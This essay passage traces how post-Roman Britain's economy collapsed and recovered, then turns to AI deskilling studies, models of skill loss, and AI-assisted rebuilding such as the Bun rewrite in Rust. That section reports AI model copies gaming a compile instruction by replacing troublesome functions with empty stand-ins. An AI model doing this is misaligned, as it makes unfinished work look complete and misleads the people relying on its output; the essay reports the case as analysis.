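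Emissions reached their highest sustained level in the first two centuries of the empire, at nearly four times the level of the late Roman Republic. They fell sharply when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in 165, and reached their lowest point during the political crisis and second great plague of the third century. The first major recovery came around 750, almost 600 years after the decline began. Earlier wars in Spain had also cut emissions, but mining usually revived when the fighting ended. This resembles the contrast in Waldinger's study of German universities, where departments recovered from bombing but not from the loss of scientists. The comparison is imperfect because wars also kill miners, and the plagues reduced demand for metal as well as the number of people who could produce it.

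Lead emissions are an imperfect guide to how well people lived. In the third century the Roman government debased its silver coins until they contained under 4% silver, and it later relied mainly on gold and copper alloy, so it needed less new silver. Britain's potteries supplied huge quantities of pottery in the late third and early fourth centuries, while lead emissions were low. Emissions had also fallen about 245 years before Roman rule in Britain ended, so the ice record cannot show what effect its end had.

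*Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019) tracks the later rise in lead pollution using 13 ice cores. Pollution in northern Greenland grew by an average of 0.2% a year between 500 and 1000, a rate that doubles it in about 350 years. By comparison, most of Japan's bombed cities had regained their relative size within 20 years. Growth was uneven. Lead pollution briefly exceeded the high Roman level between the 770s and 815, when mines were busy at Melle in France and Wirksworth in Derbyshire, but it stayed at or above that level for decades at a time only from the twelfth century. Even this may overstate the medieval recovery, because medieval mines lay further north than Roman ones and more of their smoke reached the Arctic.

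### Metal production at Aldborough

Greenland received lead from all over Europe, so a local recovery could go unnoticed there. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) reports a pollution record from close to the furnaces. Aldborough in Yorkshire was a Roman town near some of Europe's richest lead ores, and it also had large ironworks. The researchers drilled a core almost six metres long from an old river channel 500 metres away, where floods had slowly laid down silt. They tested roughly the top metre in two-centimetre slices for 56 elements. To separate pollution from ordinary soil, they compared the metals with titanium, which comes from natural dust.

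Metal production continued after Roman rule ended. Lead was already low in the late fourth century, fell a little further, and then rose slightly until the middle of the sixth. Iron dipped in the early to mid-fifth century and then rose for about a hundred years. Both fell sharply between about 550 and 600, when copper, zinc and silver were also at their lowest for 1,500 years. Lead rose again from the late eighth century. In the decades around 900, iron pollution was more than double its level in the later Middle Ages, but it had halved by about 1000.

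The dates are the weakest part of this record. They rely on a few radiocarbon measurements and two estimates of when sunlight last reached the sand, and one outlying result makes the error wide for everything before about 1100. Loveluck and colleagues checked the better-dated part of the core against written records. Lead levels rose and fell roughly in line with medieval tax rolls, and dropped when Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries put large amounts of scrap on the market. These matches are good evidence that the silt records metal production, but weaker evidence for the earlier dates, so only changes that lasted several decades are reliable before about 1100. A sixth-century fall could match the bubonic plague that reached eastern England in the 540s, but the dates are too uncertain to rule out other events.

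The Greenland cores, which are much better dated, also contain a peak in the late eighth century, which makes the start of Aldborough's revival more credible. But they cannot settle what happened in the fifth century, because Aldborough's production was then too small to stand out in the record.

Loveluck and colleagues present their result as evidence against Fleming, who they say described a total economic collapse, and suggest that "islands" of metalworkers survived. The University of Cambridge went further and announced that Britain's industrial economy did not collapse, which a core from one town cannot establish. Fleming's evidence comes mostly from lowland Britain, and Chemistry World notes that the older case for collapse also relies mainly on the south-east, so each account may be right about its own region. The fifth-century iron is also harder to interpret, because arsenic, which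 is typical of places that smelt iron from ore, follows iron closely in the core only from the sixth century. Some of the earlier iron pollution could have come from smiths reworking old metal, as they did elsewhere.

The metal measurements begin in about 345, long after lead production peaked across the empire, so they can show that metalworking continued from a late Roman level, but not that Yorkshire kept or regained its second-century output.

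### When each part of the economy recovered

The table gives separate dates for when an activity resumed and when it regained its Roman scale. Several cells have no date because the evidence is missing.

| Indicator | When it fell | When it returned | When it regained its Roman level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery in lowland Britain | Early fifth century | About 700 | Perhaps the fourteenth century, across the former western empire |
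| Coinage in Britain | New supplies ended soon after 400 | About 700, in silver | No date |
| Lead emissions across Europe | From 165 | About 750 | Briefly from the 770s to 815, then from the twelfth century |
| Iron production at Aldborough | About 550 to 600 | Early seventh century | No date, as the metal measurements begin too late |
| Stone building in Britain | Early fifth century | Seventh century, mostly with reused stone | No date, though newly quarried stone became common again from the eleventh century |
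| Towns in Britain | Before 410 in many places, then rapidly | About 700, as trading ports | No date for most; London probably by about 1300 |

London is the easiest town to compare. Estimates of its peak Roman population range from about 30,000 to 60,000, and it had probably passed the higher figure by 1300. Most of its medieval growth took place after 1100.

The Roman level depends on the measure, since lead peaked in the first century and British pottery well into the fourth. A lower baseline gives a shorter recovery. Ward-Perkins compares post-Roman Britain with southern Britain just before the Roman conquest of AD 43, which already had regional pottery industries, imported wine, silver coins and coastal trading settlements. He finds none of these reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries, and thinks the south regained that earlier level only around 700.

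By all of these measures except metalworking, recovery took longer than a human lifetime. The first potters at Ipswich lived ten or more generations after people born in southern Britain in 400. The loss was still soft, because people elsewhere had kept the skills, and for most of those centuries Britons could in principle have relearned them.

### Why Britain fell so far

The loss of state demand is the explanation that best fits the timing of the collapse. Coins stopped arriving soon after 400, and the big potteries failed in the decades around that date. According to Heritage Calling, urban life collapsed within about two generations once towns no longer had soldiers and officials as customers. In Cirencester, which had been prosperous for much of the fourth century, silt covered the paving of the marketplace and some inhabitants moved into shacks in the old amphitheatre.

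Plague explains the fall in lead after 165, and possibly the sixth-century decline at Aldborough, better than it explains the loss of the potter's wheel. The breakdown of trade is harder to separate from the loss of the state, which had protected the roads and supplied the money. But some long-distance trade continued. Tintagel in Cornwall imported wine jars and fine tableware from North Africa and what is now Turkey between the fifth and seventh centuries, perhaps in return for tin. At Birdoswald, a fort on Hadrian's Wall, the descendants of the garrison may have built the large timber halls that replaced the Roman buildings.

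State withdrawal alone does not explain why Britain did worse than its neighbours. Esmonde Cleary points out that there was generally no comparable collapse across the Channel, and thinks Fleming should have examined why. Many garden plants that the Romans had brought to both places survived better on the Continent. Ironworking at Vireux in the Ardennes continued from the first century to the sixth and beyond. One likely reason is that the new rulers of Gaul took over working estates, towns and some of the tax system, while power in lowland Britain broke up among many small groups. If so, how soon a new government could take over mattered more than the fall of the old one.

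Italy and the western Mediterranean kept some towns, coins and local industries, but Ward-Perkins warns that their fall may have been just as large, because they started from a much higher level. In parts of southern and central Italy, he finds less evidence of trade and skilled industry after the empire than in the Greek and Etruscan settlements that came before it.

### Whether ordinary people were worse off

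A poor farmer in 450 had fewer goods than a poor farmer in 350, but may have paid less tax and rent. Historians disagree about how to weigh these changes. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, Ward-Perkins criticises newer accounts in which Roman culture was quietly "transformed". He thinks the decline in living standards affected everybody, including kings. People also had a narrower diet, because many fruits, herbs and vegetables needed gardeners and paying customers. Some of these plants did not return to Britain for a thousand years or more.

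Skeletons make Roman rule itself look less beneficial. Pitt compared the remains of women and children from before and during the Roman occupation of England. *New study confirms that Roman urbanism was bad for health* (Antiquity, 2025) reports that their health worsened under Roman rule, mainly in the towns. Signs of disease also rose slightly in the countryside, but the increase was not statistically significant, according to *How Did the Roman Invasion of Britain Impact Health?* (Archaeology Magazine, 2025). Pitt suggests that overcrowding, pollution, lead and poor access to resources caused the urban decline. The comparison has a weak baseline because few skeletons survive from before the conquest, and those may not be typical.

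Life was hard in the countryside too. Rohnbogner studied the skeletons of children from Roman Britain and found high rates of infection and metabolic disease in rural areas, along with signs of hard physical labour. She suggests that rural people may have lived under oppressive conditions with limited access to resources. A farmer whose landlord had taken much of the harvest could have been better off once the landlord was gone, even if the quality of pottery also fell.

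These studies describe what people escaped but don't cover how they lived afterwards. Height allows a more direct comparison of living conditions, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Charlotte Roberts and Margaret Cox, in *Health and Disease in Britain* (2003), put the average height of men at about 169 cm in Roman Britain and 172 cm in the early Middle Ages. The increase is hard to reconcile with a long decline in nutrition for everyone. But many people moved to eastern England from across the North Sea after Roman rule ended, and they may have been taller for other reasons. The figures also don't account for those who died in the violence and disruption of the fifth century.

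Walter Scheidel goes further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), arguing that the empire's end made later growth possible. Rome had ruled most of Europe's people, and no later state ruled nearly as large a share. Europe's rulers therefore had to compete, and often had to bargain with merchants, cities and parliaments for money. A thinker or inventor whom one ruler rejected could try another. China's rulers faced less of this pressure because new dynasties repeatedly restored a large empire. Scheidel thinks this competition helped Europe to industrialise first.

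His argument is compatible with a deep collapse. It concerns growth that began more than a thousand years later, which nobody in the fifth century could have foreseen or benefited from. It also depends on what would have happened if the empire had survived, which no one can test. At most, it shows that failing to restore a lost institution can have good effects in the very long run. Judged over one lifetime, or even five, the people of lowland Britain still lost their towns, coins and crafts.

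### A society with books and trading partners

A modern country's technical knowledge is in print, and other countries can teach it or sell it what it can no longer make. These advantages seem to rule out a 300-year gap.

Post-Roman Britain remained in contact with places where the potter's wheel was still in use. Potters in Gaul went on using it, traders from the Mediterranean reached Tintagel, and people in East Anglia knew what the wheel could do, since they buried a wheel-made pot at Sutton Hoo. But the wheel did not return to Britain while potters had too few customers, and a handbook on pottery would hardly have helped. It came back around 700, at about the same time as trading towns and silver coins appeared. This supports the conclusion from the rare earth and reactor cases that skills can stay lost for decades mainly because nobody will pay for them.

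Trade can make the loss of an industry much easier to bear. In the seventh century, imports reached only the top of society. Today a country that closes its potteries can buy cheap plates for everybody, as long as it has something to sell and its money still works. Once demand returns, books also speed the recovery of skills that people can learn from them. The modern equivalent of the British collapse would therefore be the failure of money, transport and public order together, with no government able to restore them, rather than the loss of one industry.

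We can't estimate how likely that is from post-Roman Britain, which historians study because its collapse was so unusual. Even its closest neighbours avoided the worst of it. We also can't use the time Britain took to recover to predict how long a modern recovery would take, since a fifth-century village could not ask for a loan, an engineer or spare parts.

Farming is another difference, and it makes a modern collapse more dangerous. Most people in fifth-century Britain knew how to grow food, so they could survive as the economy simplified. In a rich country today, only about one or two workers in a hundred farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and machine parts from elsewhere. Such a country could not simplify as far as post-Roman Britain did without famine, which would be a physical catastrophe rather than a soft loss. Its government would therefore have much stronger reasons to intervene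 early than anyone had to help the last struggling potters at Bestwall Quarry.

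## Whether AI slows or speeds recovery

British potters gave up the wheel because too few customers were left to pay for it. AI can end a practice even while customers remain, by doing the work itself. If this deskilling (losing an ability through lack of use) is quick and hard to undo, AI will make soft losses more common and recovery slower. But AI can also write software, search archives and teach, so it could make some repairs affordable that nobody would pay for before.

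### Testing people without the machine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then had its help on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 specialists, who had almost 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients but only 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

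Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for the doctors' workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits.

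Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before the clinics adopted it. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which such software raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Either the Polish doctors had become less careful even with the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case the study overstates the loss of skill. The study also cannot show whether the skill comes back, because the clinics kept using the software on other days.

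*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a second with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the hints largely prevented this harm.

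The exam tested material that the students had just practised, so the experiment measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an old skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is simple to treat in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up. Someone who never learned the skill needs a teacher first.

In most experiments from 2026, people did worse, or at least no better, just after losing access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 practice problems with or without AI and then three more alone. The AI group did better in practice but solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared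 with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask for help, and weaker players may have asked more often.

People may also fail to notice the problem. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help did not do reliably better than the control group in later rounds without it, yet they rated their own success in those rounds more highly.

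None of these experiments followed people for long. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them, along with the Polish study, and concludes that they do not establish durable skill loss.

### Whether the skill comes back

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

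| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI phase than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using the software. One of those colleagues, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish study.

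The trial is reassuring, but it does not rule out a real loss. The figures for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. Nobody tested the doctors unaided during the AI phase, so the trial cannot show whether their skills dipped and recovered or never dipped.

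All 13 doctors had also learned to do colonoscopies before the trial began. The effects on people who train with AI from the start may matter more over a lifetime. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with such software did better later, but they studied only six doctors. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

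### A model that predicts collapse

There is little evidence on long-term effects, so the most alarming predictions come from models. *The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, places the threshold in the AI's ability, whereas Battu's model places it in the amount of human skill left. In their simulations, average human skill stays above 80% of its maximum as long as AI has less than 80% of human ability. Skill falls to 59% when AI reaches 85%, and to 16% when AI reaches 90%.

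Human skill, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term of the first equation represents learning, which requires practice and is faster when people already have some skill. The second represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Setting ε at 0.01 lets people relearn a little even from zero skill. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people and when other people are delegating.

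In these equations, full human skill remains stable until AI matches people completely. The 85% threshold comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation, which pushes some into dependence earlier. According to the paper, current evidence supports its forgetting rates but not the threshold.

Even the forgetting rates have weak support. For each of four skills, the paper calculates β from a single measured decline. The Polish figures, for instance, show a 21% fall in 12 weeks, which gives a β of 0.02 per week. Some value of β will match any single decline exactly, so the match does not test the model. The paper also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for AI. Students took the last of those tests before ChatGPT was released, so the fit provides almost no evidence about chatbots.

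The claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo does not follow from the paper's own equation. If people stop delegating altogether, D is 0, and the time needed to climb from no skill to half is

t = ln(0.51 ÷ 0.005) ÷ 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α

With the paper's usual α of 0.05, that is about 92 time steps. The supplement gives about 2,000, which is 100/α. That figure seems to come from holding relearning at its slowest speed, although in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8, much closer to 92.

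Because skill is a fraction, α is a rate per unit of time, but the paper doesn't specify the length of a time step in its simulations. If a step is one year, ten years of full delegation at the paper's usual β of 0.03 would lower skill from 0.8 to 0.59, and people would need about 20 years of practice to regain the old level. The school scores give a much slower α of 0.013, presumably per year, at which recovery from zero would take about 350 years. But the same fit gives a β of only 0.004, so skill would take about a thousand years of full delegation to fall to 0.01.

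The missing unit also makes the model hard to test. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 reached 86% of expert ability in March 2023 and later models reached 94% to 96%. AI therefore passed the threshold more than three years ago, but without the unit nobody can tell whether the collapse should have happened by now.

A rival model, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), assumes that unused skill drifts towards a default level instead of zero, and that people with less skill learn faster. If learning were proportional to the skill still missing, going from zero to half of full skill would take 0.69/α steps, or about 14 instead of 92. The forecast depends far more on which of the two assumptions is used than on any of the measured declines. Beginners at most tasks improve quickly, which supports the rival model for individuals who have teachers, but slow relearning is more plausible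 for a whole profession that has lost its teachers.

### Public agencies and trust in what is genuine

There is less evidence about public agencies that replace staff with machines than about doctors, and the clearest case involved much simpler software than today's AI. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency sent out automated debt notices under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and left them to prove the estimate wrong. Officials had previously checked such cases. The government conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful, and later agreed to repay or cancel debts of more than 400,000 people.

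The agency stopped relying on averaged income alone soon after the legal defeat because it still had staff who could ask for payslips. It would have taken longer if it had dismissed them. AI can keep records usable after staff leave, as the State Department's StateInsight tool did with USAID's databases, but people still have to act on the records.

Companies have quickly reversed similar changes. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and in 2025 it began recruiting people again because service had suffered. But customer service workers are much easier to find than forensic scientists.

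Fake content could also slow recovery by making people doubt things that are true. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. About a sixth believed he had said the words, and a third were unsure. Those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings about fake videos did not help people spot them but made people more likely to disbelieve real videos.

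Politicians can exploit doubt about whether evidence is real. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support if people had read about the scandal, but generally not if they had seen it on video. Video evidence may be less persuasive now that fakes are much better.

These experiments recorded opinions shortly after people saw the material, so they cannot show whether the doubt fades within a week or lasts for years. They also measured trust in news and politicians, which is different from generalised trust, since someone can doubt online videos and still lend a neighbour money.

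### When AI cuts the cost of rebuilding

AI has already greatly reduced the work needed for one kind of rebuilding. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a language called Zig. Bun had repeated memory faults, many of which another language, Rust, prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which nobody could have improved or repaired the existing program. He would never have done it, and calls the original choice of language "a one-way decision for a project like Bun". This is much like a soft loss, since the repair was possible and only the time and work required prevented it.

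In May 2026 Sumner moved all 535,496 lines of Bun's code to Rust in 11 days, supervising about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at a time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. For each file, one copy translated the code and two others checked the translation for mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in a good result. But the new version is public, and Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June.

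The rewrite also produced failures that resemble those of rebuilt institutions. When Sumner told the system to make the code compile, a step required before it can run, the AI copies replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. This is very close to what Pritchett calls isomorphic mimicry, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop it. After the merge, users and developers found 19 new faults, which the team fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, so, as with Fogbank, a faithful copy of the record could leave out something that mattered.

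Few lost institutions offer any of the advantages Sumner had in rewriting Bun. He could catch most mistakes because Bun had an automatic test suite that made over a million checks and did not depend on the programming language. The old program still worked, so he could always compare the new one with it. He could also approve the change himself.

### Which lost functions resemble code

A lost function resembles code if its instructions survive, someone can test the result quickly and cheaply, and nobody needs other people's consent to use it. By these standards, AI can do some of the work in the cases examined so far, but there is a good deal it cannot do.

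| Lost function | What AI could speed up | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aid management at USAID | Rewriting rules, matching records to awards | Approve spending, win back partner charities |
| Cold-case forensics | Searching files, suggesting where to look | Handle the evidence, defend it in court |
| Fogbank | Searching old records, modelling the chemistry | Make and test batches |
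| Independent courts | Drafting the reforms | Win the votes, appoint judges whom people accept |
| Trust between strangers | Detecting some frauds | Behave honestly for long enough to be believed |

Robots may take over some of the hands-on work, but recovery also depends on people with authority. Even if an AI system drafts a perfect law for a new forensic service, a minister still has to agree to fund it.

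Suppose that rebuilding the livestock laboratory costs 60, with 20 for software, procedures and paperwork, and 40 for training staff and convincing trading partners that its tests are sound. That is above the limit of 52 worked out earlier, so the laboratory stays closed. If AI cuts the first part by nine tenths, the total falls to 42 and rebuilding becomes worthwhile. Even if AI cut the first part to zero, the total would still be 40.

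AI could also reduce the larger part if it speeds up training. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports that Nigerian pupils who spent six weeks in an after-school programme with an AI tutor gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test compared with pupils outside the programme. Pupils in the programme also got extra lessons and guidance from teachers, so the AI may not account for the whole gain. In the Turkish experiment, the tutor version that more than doubled practice scores prevented harm to exam scores but did little to raise them.

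### If the rebuilding tool is missing

Cheap rebuilding also makes closure more tempting, because the government does better to close the laboratory if rebuilding costs less than 40. It then relies on having the AI when an outbreak threatens.

Fable, the model Sumner used for the rewrite, soon became unavailable for a time because the US government had imposed export controls, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A gap of under three weeks would hardly matter to a project that takes years, but it could ruin an emergency response.

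Suppose that rebuilding the laboratory costs 30 with AI and 80 without it. If the AI is certain to be available, closing the laboratory is worth 0.2 × (52 − 30) = 4.4, against 2.4 for keeping it open. If the AI has a probability q of being unavailable when the country needs the laboratory, closing is worth 4.4 × (1 − q), which is more than 2.4 until q exceeds about 45%. On an ordinary day, the chance of losing access to AI is far lower than that. But if the government closed the laboratory because an AI system had taken over its tests, the country will need the laboratory mainly when that system fails. The same fault or attack could also disable the AI needed for rebuilding, and q could then be close to 1.

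A government can lower this risk by keeping a copy of a capable model on its own computers and by making some people practise without AI. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand at quiet times. In simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, doing a fifth of tasks without AI nearly doubled the skill people kept, from 0.16 to 0.31 of the maximum. That much skill would still be a poor reserve for an emergency, but it could leave enough people able to teach the others.

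An AI tool can also be available but controlled by someone who benefits from the loss. Citizens who want to remove a company or ruler that controls the AI cannot count on it to help them organise, trace money or draft a new constitution. Foreign suppliers can cause a milder version of this problem by withholding technology, as China did when it banned exports of rare earth technology. Open models that anyone can run make such control harder, but they give the same help to people who want to block the repair. The problem is worse in gradual disempowerment, because people would need the AI's help to recover the influence they had lost to it.

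Distrust of AI would do most damage where the lost function works only if people believe its results. An AI system might reanalyse old forensic samples accurately, but a jury that distrusts the system will not convict on its evidence, and a trading partner may reject its livestock tests. More accurate AI does not solve this unless people can check its results independently. Sumner could check his rewrite with a million automatic checks that already existed. A court would need examiners who can repeat the test by hand, and a government relying on cheap rebuilding is likely to have let them go among the first.
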